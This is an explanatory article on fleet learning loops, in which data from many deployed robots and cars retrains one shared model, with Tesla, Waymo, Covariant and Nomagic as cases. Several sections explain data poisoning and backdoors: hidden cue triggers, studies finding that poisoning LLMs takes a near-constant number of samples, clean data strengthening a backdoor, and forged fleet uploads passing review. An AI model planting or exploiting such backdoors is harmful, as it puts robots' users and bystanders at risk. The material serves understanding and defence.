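# Fleet learning loops: how data from many deployed robots retrains one shared model, and how bad data from a few can change them all

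## How a fleet learning loop works and how part of the data can change the whole model

In a fleet learning loop, deployed robots or self-driving cars send recordings of their work to a central store. Engineers use the pooled recordings to retrain the shared model, the single model that every machine runs, and then send the new version back to the whole fleet. In robotics, the shared model is usually a policy, which turns what a robot senses into its next actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

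Companies build these loops because robot data are scarce. As Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), language models could learn from text that already existed, but no comparable public stock of robot recordings exists. Paying people to create one by steering robots remotely is expensive, whereas deployed robots produce recordings as a by-product of their work. Pooling these recordings also lets the whole fleet learn from a rare event that only one robot encountered. But it means that unrepresentative, faulty or malicious recordings from one site can change the behaviour of robots that had no part in making them.

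### One turn of the loop

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a hypothetical fleet of wheeled robots with arms that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the pulls keep stalling, although the approach and the grasp look correct in the logs. The drawers there turn out to have a soft-close damper and a catch.

Each robot records what its cameras see, how its joints move and what commands its controller receives. One recorded attempt at a drawer is an episode. Episodes can take up a lot of storage. In the 96-robot experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), one episode of packing a phone took up 1.58 GB, and each robot finished one about every four minutes, producing roughly 24 GB an hour. A large fleet therefore has good reason to upload only some of its data. A collection trigger, which is a rule or small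 classifier on the machine, selects what to upload. Tesla's cars also use collection triggers. The kitchen robots upload every intervention (a moment when a human takes over) and every pull whose force leaves the expected range, but only a sample of the routine successes. Interventions and abnormal pulls therefore make up a larger share of the central store than of the robots' actual work.

After the upload, people or software label the episodes. A label can be as simple as "success" or "failure", or it can mark a takeover as a demonstration of how to recover. Engineers then train a candidate model on the enlarged store. They test both the candidate and the old model on drawers not used in training, some at the failing site and some elsewhere, and keep the old model unless the candidate does better. A careful operator then uses a staged release, sending the new model to a small part of the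 fleet first and to more robots only if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, a rollback returns the machines to the previous version.

The monograph writes one round of this as a short set of equations. Leaving out the simulator that it also updates in each round, they reduce to

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \text{Curate}(\text{Collect}(\pi_k)), \qquad \pi_{k+1} = \text{Accept}(\text{Train}(D_{k+1}),\ \pi_k)$$

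Here $\pi_k$ is the policy on the robots in round $k$ and $D_k$ is the store of training data. "Curate" covers checking and labelling, and "Accept" is the comparison with the old model. In this version, old data stay in the store, so a bad batch keeps influencing later models until someone removes it.

The robotaxi company Waymo lists much the same steps in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Automated systems and rider feedback flag problems, Waymo extracts the relevant data, and automatic labellers categorise it. The company then retrains its models and checks them in simulation and then under its safety framework. This is Waymo's own outline, and it doesn't include figures for how often a check stops a new model.

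### How the loop differs from training once

The current policy $\pi_k$ is part of the loop's "Collect" step, so each new model affects what data the robots record next. For example, a robot that always pulls gently produces no recordings of hard pulls. A model trained once on a fixed dataset cannot alter its data. Waymo reports in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual data. Earlier versions of its software therefore chose the manoeuvres in most of the driving the company can learn from.

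Engineers want some of this feedback because it records the situations that a robot's own policy leads it into. A policy trained only on expert demonstrations has seen only the situations that experts get into. One small mistake can take the robot somewhere the demonstrations do not cover, where its next action is likely to be worse. The Shanghai monograph sets out the classic result: if a copied policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the experts' situations, its performance over a task of $T$ steps can fall short of the experts' by an amount that grows like $T^2\epsilon$. With a method called DAgger, experts also label the situations that the learner's own policy reaches. Under the assumptions of the analysis, the bound on this shortfall then grows only in proportion to $T$, so doubling the length of a task doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it.

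The feedback can also narrow the data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examined classifiers whose predictions enter later training sets, and found that retraining improved accuracy while increasing bias. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a related loop in which decisions change how much data arrives from each population, until some populations shrink in the training data or disappear from it. Neither paper is about robots, but a fleet could lose data in a similar way. If an office switches off an unreliable kitchen robot, it also stops sending recordings of the drawers the robot couldn't handle.

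### Learning from recorded actions and from outcomes

Fleets mostly learn in one of two ways. One is imitation learning. The training program gives the model what the robot sensed at some moment, the model predicts the next action, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to bring the prediction closer to the recorded action. The program treats the recorded action as correct, so if that action was bad, the model learns to copy it.

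Reinforcement learning improves a policy using the outcomes of attempts at a task. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. Each episode earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, learned from the pooled episodes to estimate the reward each action was likely to lead to. Training then shifted the policy towards actions with higher estimates while keeping it close to a reference policy. Failed and half-finished attempts help the critic tell good actions from bad ones, whereas plain imitation can't use them this way.

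Imitation is therefore vulnerable to errors in the recorded actions, and reinforcement learning to errors in the outcome labels or the definition of success. If the reward covers only success, a robot that scratches the cupboard while opening the drawer still gets the full reward. Some methods combine the two approaches. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots imitate their own successful episodes, and the failures only determine which successes get more weight.

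### One objective, two sites

However the error is defined, training on pooled data usually comes down to minimising a weighted sum:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L_i(\theta)$ is the model's average error on data from source $i$, and $w_i$ is source $i$'s share of the training weight. A source might be a robot, a customer, a site or a city. The weight $w_i$ can differ from the source's share of the fleet because collection triggers affect which data is stored, and engineers can sample some episodes more often than others during training.

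Suppose the kitchen robots learn by imitation how far from an obstacle to stop. Site A supplies 90% of the data, and its operators stop the robot 1.0 m away. Site B supplies 10%. Its floor is slippery, so its operators stop 2.0 m away. The cameras do not show the difference in grip, and the observations from the two sites look the same. The model has to give one distance, $a$, for both. With squared error, training minimises

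$$0.9\,(a-1.0)^2 + 0.1\,(a-2.0)^2$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $a = 0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 2.0 = 1.1$ m.

| Stopping distance | Error at site A | Error at site B | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 m | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 m | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 m | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

No operator at either site ever stopped at 1.1 m, but that distance gives the lowest pooled squared error, even though the error at site B is 81 times the error at site A. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, state the general rule for imitation with squared error: the best prediction is the average action for the given observation, which may be one that nobody demonstrated. They add that a real network may instead settle on one of the demonstrated actions. With absolute error instead, the best prediction is the weighted median, so the model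 would stop at 1.0 m everywhere and site B would have no effect until it held half the weight.

A model can also learn the whole distribution of recorded actions and sample from it each time it acts. Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action step by step, aim to do this. In the example, such a model stops at 2.0 m about one time in ten at both sites. This hardly helps site B, where the robot still stops too close about nine times in ten.

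Real models may not reproduce the proportions this exactly. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, 2026) cites earlier findings that diffusion policies memorise one action per observation when data are sparse. In a block-pushing task in *IMLE Policy* (2025), a diffusion policy favoured one of two demonstrated directions near the block's edge, and a policy trained with flow matching, a related method, averaged them. Even a policy that has learned both strategies can switch between them partway through a task, according to *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026).

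The conflict disappears if the observations identify the site. With a wheel-slip reading, or just a site label, a large enough model could learn 1.0 m for site A and 2.0 m for site B. Machado and Antonelo describe the same remedy in driving, where a command such as "turn left" specifies which of several valid actions the model should copy at a junction. This information has to stay with the recording, though. In an example from the Shanghai monograph, a robot carries a heavy load, and an action that was correct for that load becomes a wrong label once the record of the load is lost.

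### Rare, missing and unusual data

As in the stopping example, common data can outweigh rare data when different sources call for different actions in situations the model can't tell apart. Feedback can then make the imbalance worse. If the staff at site B react to near misses by using the robots half as much, site B supplies 5 episodes for every 90 from site A, and a model trained only on the new data stops at about 1.05 m.

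Collection triggers can have the opposite effect. Suppose the staff at site B take over whenever a robot comes within 2.0 m of an obstacle, and the robots upload every takeover. If this raises site B's share of the training weight to half, the model stops at 1.5 m everywhere, which is still too close for site B and needlessly far for site A. Changing the weights would change this shared distance, but the model still couldn't set the right distance for each site because nobody recorded grip.

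Situations missing from the data cause a different problem. If no robot has ever recorded an approach to a glass door, the training objective contains no term for them. Two models can then have identical training error while one stops at the door and the other drives into it. Each model's behavior at the door depends on how it generalizes from the situations it was trained on.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) produced this problem on a real robot arm in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model pretrained on large robot datasets, on two sets of recordings. One set paired camera position A with one instruction, and the other paired camera position B with a different instruction, so the model could fit the data equally well by following either the instruction or the camera position. When the researchers gave the second instruction with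 the camera in position A, the robot tended to carry out the first one. Its success rate on such unseen pairings was 0.2. Adding recordings of a third object from both camera positions raised the rate to 0.75.

Their mathematics explains why pooling separate sites invites this. Take two equally large sets of recordings with no tasks and no camera positions in common, and assume that task and camera position vary independently within each set. The normalised mutual information between the two factors, which is 0 if the camera position gives no clue to the task and 1 if it gives the task away completely, is then

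$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ measures the variety within the sets, as a sum of entropies in bits. With one task and one camera position per site, $C = 0$ and the value is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common camera positions at each site, $C = 8$ and the value falls to one third. Variety helps only if it is of the right kind. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues went from 2 camera positions to 10 but gave each task its own position, and one model's success on unseen pairings dropped to zero.

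A few examples can also determine how the model responds to an unusual cue, because the ordinary data don't contain that cue. For example, the stopping model could include a term for orange cones, making it $a + bc$, where $c$ is 1 if a cone is in view and 0 otherwise. Ten thousand ordinary episodes contain no cone and set $a$ at 1.1 m. In ten more episodes, a cone is in view and the robot stops only 0.2 m away. The squared-error fit is then $b = -0.9$, so the robot stops at 0.2 m whenever it sees a cone. Another million ordinary episodes would cut the cone episodes' share of the data from 0.1% to about 0.001% but leave $b$ unchanged, because they all have $c = 0$. A test without cones would not reveal the problem.

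The cone episodes could be an innocent quirk of one site. If someone plants them deliberately, they are poisoning, and behaviour that appears only with the cue is a backdoor. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a version of this argument for classifiers. When the cue changes a feature that ordinary data never use, the number of examples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data. Their proof assumes a learner that only minimises training error, and they also show that some learning problems allow no such attack. A penalty on large parameters, common in practice, could shrink $b$ when the cone episodes carry very little weight.

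Experiments with large language models are consistent with the theory. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed nearly constant, although the largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest.

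Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 carried the patch, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. They propose that the classifier could at first attribute the false label to either the patch or the digits 0 to 4, because the two had always appeared together, and that the clean pictures ruled out the digits. In their experiments, the effect was largest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, as it would tend to in a fleet doing one job at many sites.

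There is less evidence about how very small shares of altered data affect robots. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), five altered episodes made a robot arm drop an object when the cue was present, while its normal performance stayed high. But those five episodes were a tenth of the training set.

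## Tesla's data engine

Tesla has one of the best-known fleet learning loops. Recordings from customers' cars help train its driver-assistance software, Autopilot, and a more capable version called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work at the time, called the loop the "data engine". *Andrej Karpathy Talks Tesla Autopilot & Multi-Task Learning* (Morris, 2019) covers a 2019 talk in which he described its steps: build a dataset, train a network, deploy it, add the cases it gets wrong to the dataset, and repeat.

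In those years the loop mostly trained networks to recognise what was around the car, while hand-written code made many of the driving decisions. Today a single network turns camera images into steering and acceleration, so the recordings also train it to drive.

### Shadow mode, triggers and labels in 2021

The most detailed public account of the older design describes a project to remove radar from the cars. Tesla wanted a network that could estimate the distance, speed and acceleration of other vehicles from video alone. Karpathy explained the method at a computer vision conference in June 2021. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), engineers trained a first network and put it on customers' cars in shadow mode, in which it processed live camera images but issued no commands. Tesla then compared its output with the older network's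 output, the radar data and the driver's behaviour.

These comparisons can expose errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If the new network puts a lorry 60 m ahead and the radar puts it 40 m ahead, at least one of them is wrong, and an engineer has a reason to look at the clip. Some of Tesla's collection triggers searched for such disagreements, between camera and radar or between two cameras. Others searched for scenes engineers expected to be hard, such as tunnel exits and cars with objects on their roofs. TechTalks reports more than 200 triggers, and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* gives the exact figure as 221, all written by hand.

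An audience member asked whether software could invent the triggers instead. Karpathy thought this would be very hard, because general triggers wouldn't match the network's errors. A person had to realise that leaving a tunnel was a problem. The loop could therefore find problems that Tesla's engineers had thought of and problems that made two sources disagree. If both networks and the radar missed the same object, only the driver's reaction could reveal it.

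Tesla labelled the uploaded clips on its own servers, which could run networks too slow for a car. Labelling programs there also had the whole clip, so if blowing snow hid a vehicle for a second, they could work out its position from the frames before and after. Tesla checked the results against radar readings and had people correct them. By August 2021 it had more than 1,000 labellers of its own, CleanTechnica reported from the company's AI Day that month. It had brought the work in-house because an outside supplier was slow and its labels were poor.

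According to Dynamically Typed, Tesla's engineers turned wrong predictions into unit tests, which are small automatic checks for later versions, and added similar examples to the training set. At AI Day, they showed an example in which an early network lost track of the car in front when a truck shed snow over the road. Tesla had its fleet collect similar clips and labelled 10,000 of them within a week. After retraining, the network kept track of the hidden car.

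Tesla went through this loop seven times. By the end, the dataset took up 1.5 petabytes and held about one million 10-second clips with six billion labelled objects. TechTalks and Dynamically Typed agree on all these numbers, and Shapiro's *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs* gives the same clip count and size. All three rely on Karpathy's talk, so their agreement shows that they reported him correctly but does not confirm Tesla's count.

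The figures are at least consistent with each other. They imply 1.5 GB per clip, and eight cameras recording 36 frames a second produce 2,880 images in ten seconds, so each image would take up about half a megabyte. That is plausible for a compressed image of 1,280 by 960 pixels, the resolution given in HackMD's *Tesla Vision*, a viewer's notes on the talk. The figures also imply 6,000 labelled objects per clip, or about 17 at each instant, so the six billion almost certainly includes the same car many times, once for each frame it appears in.

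Tesla had more than a million cars on the road, but the million clips it trained on total only about 116 days of continuous driving by one car. What the network learned therefore depended heavily on which clips Tesla chose.

### How a trigger reaches a car

Karpathy's patent *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, which Tesla filed in 2019 and the European Patent Office granted in 2025, describes how a company can start collecting data on a new kind of scene without updating the driving software. A patent covers what a company might do, so it doesn't show whether Tesla uses this method.

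Suppose the network has trouble with tunnel exits. Engineers first gather a small set of examples, perhaps 100 or 1,000, some with tunnel exits and some without. They run these through a copy of the network that is already on the cars and take the output of one of its middle layers, a list of numbers $h$. They then train a small classifier on these lists. In its simplest form it computes a score

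$$s = v \cdot h + b$$

where $v$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the car keeps the recording if $s$ exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

The car already computes $h$ while it drives, so running the classifier adds little work. If $h$ has 1,024 numbers, so does $v$, and the classifier fits in a tiny file. Tesla can send it over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection, and the patent describes cars collecting examples of the new scene within minutes. One car might store 50 to 100 such classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time.

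Each trigger can also have conditions. It might apply only in certain places, at dawn and dusk, on one type of vehicle, or just after the self-driving system disengages. In one example, a car uploads at most once every 30 minutes, and only after it has been driving for at least 20, to save bandwidth and avoid near-duplicates. This excludes every trip shorter than 20 minutes, which can skew the data towards long journeys.

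A classifier trained on so few examples will miss some scenes, for instance when it sees an object from an unusual angle. To catch these, the server described in the patent can order every car near a location to upload recordings, whatever the classifier's score, once enough cars have sent recordings from there. People or a more accurate model then check the uploads, discard the false hits and label the rest for retraining.

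The classifier is also limited by the network it is supposed to help improve. If two kinds of scene produce the same $h$, no choice of $v$ can separate them. Engineers can take $h$ from an earlier layer, which usually keeps more detail from the image, but they first need to know that $h$ is missing something.

### From labelled objects to imitated drivers

Tesla was already learning from human driving in 2019. That April, Elon Musk described a network that predicted the path of a road around a blind bend. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), the network had learned this from the routes that ordinary drivers took, and Tesla could use recordings made with Autopilot on or off.

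Tesla made a bigger change in 2024, when it replaced much of its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end network, first for city streets and then, at the end of September, for highways (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving software*). In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained that the network takes in video and other sensor data and outputs the next action. It can still learn to mark vehicles or road edges as a side task, but the driving no longer depends on an explicit list of them.

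Elluswamy's main argument for the change is that programmers can't write down what people want from a driver. He gives the example of a large puddle on a two-way road that is clear for a long way ahead. Going around the puddle means entering the oncoming lane, which a car should normally avoid, but most people would do it here. How early to brake is also a matter of judgement that depends on speed and situation. Recordings of human drivers contain many such judgements, without anyone having to turn them into rules.

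Recordings of human driving also contain bad judgements. Radar could check the labels when Tesla trained a network to estimate the distance to a lorry, but no instrument can check whether a driver braked at the right moment. Imitation learning copies the driver whether or not the judgement was good, so choosing which driving to keep is a safety decision. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy said that some human drivers are dangerous and "do horrible things for no good reason".

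Suppose the network, running in shadow mode, predicts a full stop at a junction while the driver rolls through at walking pace. A trigger that looks for disagreements would pick up this clip, along with one in which the network predicted a stop for a sign that faced a different road. The first clip is a bad demonstration and the second is a valuable correction, but the trigger detects only the disagreement. A person or a program has to decide which clip the network should imitate. Elluswamy did not explain in his 2025 talk how Tesla makes that choice.

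Besides imitation, Elluswamy mentions training the network with reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the car drives for a long time and the program checks that it hits nothing. This could correct a bad habit that leads to simulated crashes. It would do less about a habit that is illegal or inconsiderate but rarely causes a crash, unless the reward also penalizes it. He doesn't say how much Tesla relies on each method.

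### Choosing from 500 years of driving a day

Tesla's fleet now produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving data every day, according to Teslarati's report on the 2025 talk. Elluswamy said this was more than the company could ever store. At that rate, the fleet matches the amount of driving in the 2021 dataset in about 55 seconds.

FSD itself probably does only a minority of this driving. Elluswamy said that by June 2026 Tesla had put the software on 1.3 million vehicles, which had driven more than 10 billion miles with it. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) put the daily total at about 29 million miles in late April, up from 14 million at the start of the year. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, 29 million miles is about 110 years of driving, or around a fifth of the 500 years. If that is roughly right, Tesla, unlike Waymo, still has far more human driving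 than machine driving to choose from. But because FSD's daily mileage doubled in four months, its decisions shape a growing share of what the cars record.

In 2025 Elluswamy listed three ways of finding useful clips: explicit triggers, small networks that detect particular scenes, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. All three resemble the methods of 2019 to 2021, but the clips now train actions as well as perception. He credits them for some of the system's most impressive driving. In one video, a car ahead spins on a slippery highway, and the Tesla starts braking at roughly 4 m/s² before the other car hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane.

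He also offers a counterexample to the idea that a model works only where its data come from. He said in 2026 that the software had trained on "literally zero China data" when Tesla first released it there. He showed a video of it backing up along a narrow mountain road until an oncoming car could pass. But a company chooses which videos to show, and no one can tell from a handful of successes how often the software failed on Chinese roads.

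Outside researchers doubted in 2021 that collecting more clips would be enough. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich called training on ever more data to reach near-perfect driving "doomed to fail". Tesla now runs robotaxis with nobody inside in Austin, Houston and Dallas, so it has got much further than his forecast suggested. Kilian Weinberger of Cornell made the narrower point in the same article that some cases are unique and nobody can train for them in advance. The car has to handle those by generalising from other scenes, as it did in China.

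### How selection sets a scene's weight

If $w_s$ is the share of training that goes to scene $s$, then

$$w_s = \frac{f_s\,u_s\,k_s\,m_s}{\sum_r f_r\,u_r\,k_r\,m_r}$$

Here $f_s$ is the scene's share of all driving, $u_s$ is the chance that a car uploads it, $k_s$ is the chance that Tesla then labels and keeps it, and $m_s$ is how often the training program draws each kept clip, relative to an ordinary one. The denominator sums over all scenes so that the shares add up to 1.

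The numbers in this example are invented because Tesla hasn't published the real ones. A fleet that does 500 years of driving a day covers a billion 10-second stretches in less than a day. One stretch in 100,000 has a loose tyre in the road, and the same proportion have a horse and cart. Engineers have written a trigger that catches half of the tyres. Nobody thought to write one for horses and carts, so cars upload those clips only as part of a random sample of one stretch in 10,000. Tesla keeps 80% of the uploaded tyre clips and 20% of the random sample, and it draws each tyre clip for training three times as often as a clip from the random sample.

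| | Loose tyre | Horse and cart | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretches driven | 10,000 | 10,000 | 999,980,000 |
| Clips uploaded | 5,000 | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Clips kept | 4,000 | 0.2 | about 20,000 |
| Draws in training | 12,000 | 0.2 | about 20,000 |
| Share of driving | 0.001% | 0.001% | 99.998% |
| Share of training | 37.5% | 0.0006% | 62.5% |

Tyres appear in one stretch of road in 100,000 but in more than a third of the training data. Horses and carts are just as common on the road, but the dataset will probably contain none. Because an engineer thought of tyres and not of horses and carts, the two scenes differ by a factor of 60,000 in training.

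Tyres are deliberately overweighted, which does little harm when the model can recognise a tyre clearly but matters more when the image is ambiguous. Suppose one in 10,000 dark shapes of a certain kind on the road is a tyre and the rest are patches of tar. The patches enter the dataset only through the random sample, so selection multiplies the odds of a tyre by 60,000, from 1:9,999 to about 6:1. A model that learned these proportions would treat such a shape as a tyre 86% of the time, and the car might brake hard for tar.

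The false hits could help here. If the tyre trigger also fires wrongly on one stretch in 100,000, cars upload about 10,000 false hits along with the 5,000 real tyres. Many of the false hits will be the tar patches that look like tyres. The table assumes that reviewers throw them out, which is one option in Karpathy's patent but could make the model drive worse. Another option is to label them as negative examples and train on them, which would bring the mix of ambiguous shapes in the training data much closer to the mix on the road.

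With an end-to-end network, $k_s$ also covers which drivers' behaviour Tesla selects. The 4,000 tyre clips show how 4,000 drivers reacted. If most of them swerved without checking the next lane and Tesla kept those clips, the selection would make that swerving more common in the training data, along with the tyres.

### Tests drawn from the same fleet

Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest part of building the system. He explained in 2025 that a network can match recorded drivers closely and still drive badly once it is in control. This also limits shadow mode, which can show that the network would have steered differently from the driver, but not where the car would have ended up a few seconds later.

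Tesla therefore built a simulator from another neural network. The driving network produces actions from video, and the simulator uses past video and an action to generate what the cameras would record next. Tesla runs the two in a loop, so the driving network's actions affect the video it receives next. Engineers can also start the simulation from a real failure. In one case, a car passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. When Tesla replayed the scene with newer software, the car left more room. Engineers can use the simulator to alter a recording too, for example by making a car in the next lane cut in front.

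Both the tests and the simulator depend on the fleet's data, however. A random sample of driving would be mostly dull highway miles, so Tesla uses the data engine to assemble a more balanced test set. As a result, the same triggers can affect both training and testing. In the worked example, the horse and cart would be missing from the training set and very likely from the test set too, so a good test score would not measure how well the model handles them.

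Elluswamy explained in 2026 that the simulator trains on the same dataset as the driving network. He argues that engineers can use it to go beyond that data by inserting rare events. This works well for a car cutting in, because the recordings contain plenty of cars and lane changes. If they contain no horses and carts, engineers have less reason to trust how a simulated horse moves. Replayed failures only cover problems that somebody has already found. In 2021, Tesla had shadow mode and tests built from old errors, but it still had to withdraw version 10.3 of FSD shortly after release.

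### What outsiders cannot check

Tesla publishes mileage and safety comparisons, but these reveal little about the training data. Elluswamy says that driving with FSD is twice as safe as driving manually with Tesla's active safety features. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, acknowledges that this could bias such comparisons. For example, drivers might use it less at night or around construction zones. A study on fixed routes in six European cities partly addresses this problem.

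Independent figures are also hard to interpret. Tesla had never released its internal results when Hetzner wrote about them in January 2025, so outsiders used reports that owners submitted to a tracking website. These showed 724 highway miles between critical interventions for version 13.2, up from 85 for version 12.5. But the 12.5 figure included builds from before highway driving switched to the end-to-end system, and the improvement among later builds alone was much more gradual. In cities, the figure rose from 21 miles to 40. These figures don't separate the effect of better data selection from that of a different network or a faster computer in the car.

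To calculate $w_s$ for a real scene, an outsider would need to know the mix of places and road types in the training set, the triggers and their conditions, how many clips reviewers reject and why, and whether some drivers' clips count for more than others'. The public accounts give examples of triggers and overall totals, but no breakdown that would let anyone calculate how much training weight goes to, say, snowy roads or school zones.

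Outsiders also can't tell how well Tesla could detect a tampered upload. The review in Karpathy's patent confirms that an image shows a tunnel exit, so a convincing forgery could pass. Rare scenes would be the most vulnerable. In the worked example, 400 forged tyre clips that passed review would make up 9% of the tyre clips Tesla kept, even though the fleet had driven a billion stretches of road. In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy briefly listed ways to find useful clips but did not discuss how Tesla verifies that a clip came unaltered from one of its cars.

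## Warehouse robots that pool experience across customers and sites

A warehouse company can grade its robots' work more easily than Tesla can decide which drivers are worth copying, because an item either reaches the right box or it doesn't. Covariant and Nomagic, which supply robotic arms to online retailers, train shared models on recordings from many customers' warehouses. Amazon pools recordings from the mobile robots in its own warehouses to train models of how whole fleets move.

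### What warehouses have in common and how they differ

Covariant's picking robots often complete 1,000 cycles an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to *Giving Robots Human-like Reasoning Capabilities*, the company's account of its model by Sohn, Nagabandi and colleagues. In each cycle, an arm lifts an item out of a bin and puts it down somewhere else. At that rate, an arm can make more than 60 attempts in the time the phone-packing robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* needed for one.

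Software can label most of these attempts without a person watching. A pressure reading shows whether a suction cup has sealed against something, and a barcode scan can confirm that it's the right item. If the robot gets stuck and calls a remote operator, the call marks a failure. These labels suit reinforcement learning, but they can be wrong. When two shirts stick together, the cup seals and the scanner may read only one barcode, so the software records a success.

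Pooling helps most with rare events. Suppose one package in a million splits when a robot grips it. In a warehouse where robots make 100,000 picks a month, this would happen about once every ten months. Nomagic says its robots make two million picks a month for the fashion retailer Zalando alone (Kahn, 2026, *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*). At that volume, a package would split about twice a month.

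Warehouses differ in their goods, packaging, lighting and robot cells, and the goods change over time. *What Does It Actually Take to Trust a Robot in Production?* (Landau, 2026) summarises a discussion between engineers from Nomagic and Addverb Robotics, hosted by Landau's company, which sells data tools to robotics firms. Nomagic's Wojtek Jivurski said that performance drops in winter, when big puffer jackets fill the bins. Addverb's engineer warned that good test scores don't predict how well a model will work in a new building where the lighting differs slightly from the training data.

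The busiest sites can also dominate the data. Suppose a fashion warehouse supplies two million picks a month and an electronics warehouse supplies 50,000. If training draws on all picks equally, electronics makes up 2.4% of the training data. If the company keeps only failed picks, and robots fail on 1% of clothing picks and 5% of electronics picks, the electronics share rises to 11%.

An average over both sites could then hide a regression, a task that the new model handles worse than the old one. If an update cut failures on clothes from 1% to 0.5% but doubled them on electronics from 5% to 10%, the overall success rate could still rise from 98.9% to 99.3%. Jivurski said that Nomagic breaks its results down by item category instead of relying on total throughput, which would expose this problem. It might not expose a lighting problem at one site that slightly affects every category there.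 Landau doesn't mention a breakdown by site.

### Covariant's pooled picks

OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, citing a lack of data, MIT Technology Review reports in *An OpenAI spinoff has built an AI model that helps robots learn*. Three of OpenAI's early researchers had already left in 2017 to found Covariant, which obtained data by selling working robots to retailers such as Crate & Barrel and Bonprix. Pieter Abbeel, one of the founders, soon told customers that Covariant's systems in Europe and North America were "already learning from one another", according to NVIDIA's *Covariant Unveils AI-Powered Warehouse Robots*.

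In March 2024 Covariant announced RFM-1, a model with eight billion parameters. TLDR's *Covariant Announces a Universal AI Platform for Robots* (2024) reports that the model's inputs include images, video, joint angles, force readings and the strength of the suction cups' grip. Peter Chen, then the chief executive, said in RoboticsTomorrow's *Covariant Introduces RFM-1 to Give Robots the Human-like Ability to Reason* (2024) that the company had collected tens of millions of trajectories from robots at dozens of customers. A trajectory is a recording of a robot's movements, much like an episode. Covariant also used material from the public web, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

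Tens of millions of recordings is a modest number for a robot fleet, since a hundred arms each making 1,000 picks an hour would make ten million picks in 100 hours. Unless its robots were idle most of the time, Covariant probably trained on only a selection of their work, and Sohn and colleagues don't explain how it chose. They wanted recordings from customers because, they say, most research datasets show slow robots in laboratories, whereas commercial robots have to work fast and accurately.

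Even so, the model struggled with a simple request from the magazine's reporter to return a banana to one of the bins. The robot picked up a sponge, an apple and several other things before it succeeded. Chen said the model didn't understand the new concept and might not work well "where you don't have good training data". Picking arms rarely need to put an item back where it came from, so even a very large collection of picks may contain few examples of this.

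Covariant has published little about how its loop works. The suction and force readings could show whether a grasp succeeded, but Sohn and colleagues don't specify what counts as a success in training. They give no retraining interval and don't say whether a customer can keep its recordings out of the training data or stay on an old version of the model. Their figures of 1,000 cycles an hour and more than 99% precision are for Covariant's robots in general, so they don't show how performance changed with RFM-1 or how much of it came from pooling.

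Operators' advice could also spread through the pool. RFM-1 can ask for help with a difficult item. *Conversational Robots* describes a demonstration in which an operator told the robot to move 2 cm from the top of the object and knock it over gently. This let the robot find another way to pick up the item. Sohn and colleagues say the robot can reuse the new strategy later. That could save an engineer's visit, but a strategy that is safe for a box of socks could break a bottle. They don't say whether one customer's advice affects robots at other sites, or who checks it first.

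### What Amazon got with the licence

On August 30, 2024, Amazon announced that it had hired three of Covariant's founders and licensed Covariant's models (Michel, 2024, *Amazon hires three of the founders of AI robotics company Covariant*). GeekWire reported that about a quarter of Covariant's staff were expected to move with them. The licence was non-exclusive, and Covariant continued as a separate company under new leaders.

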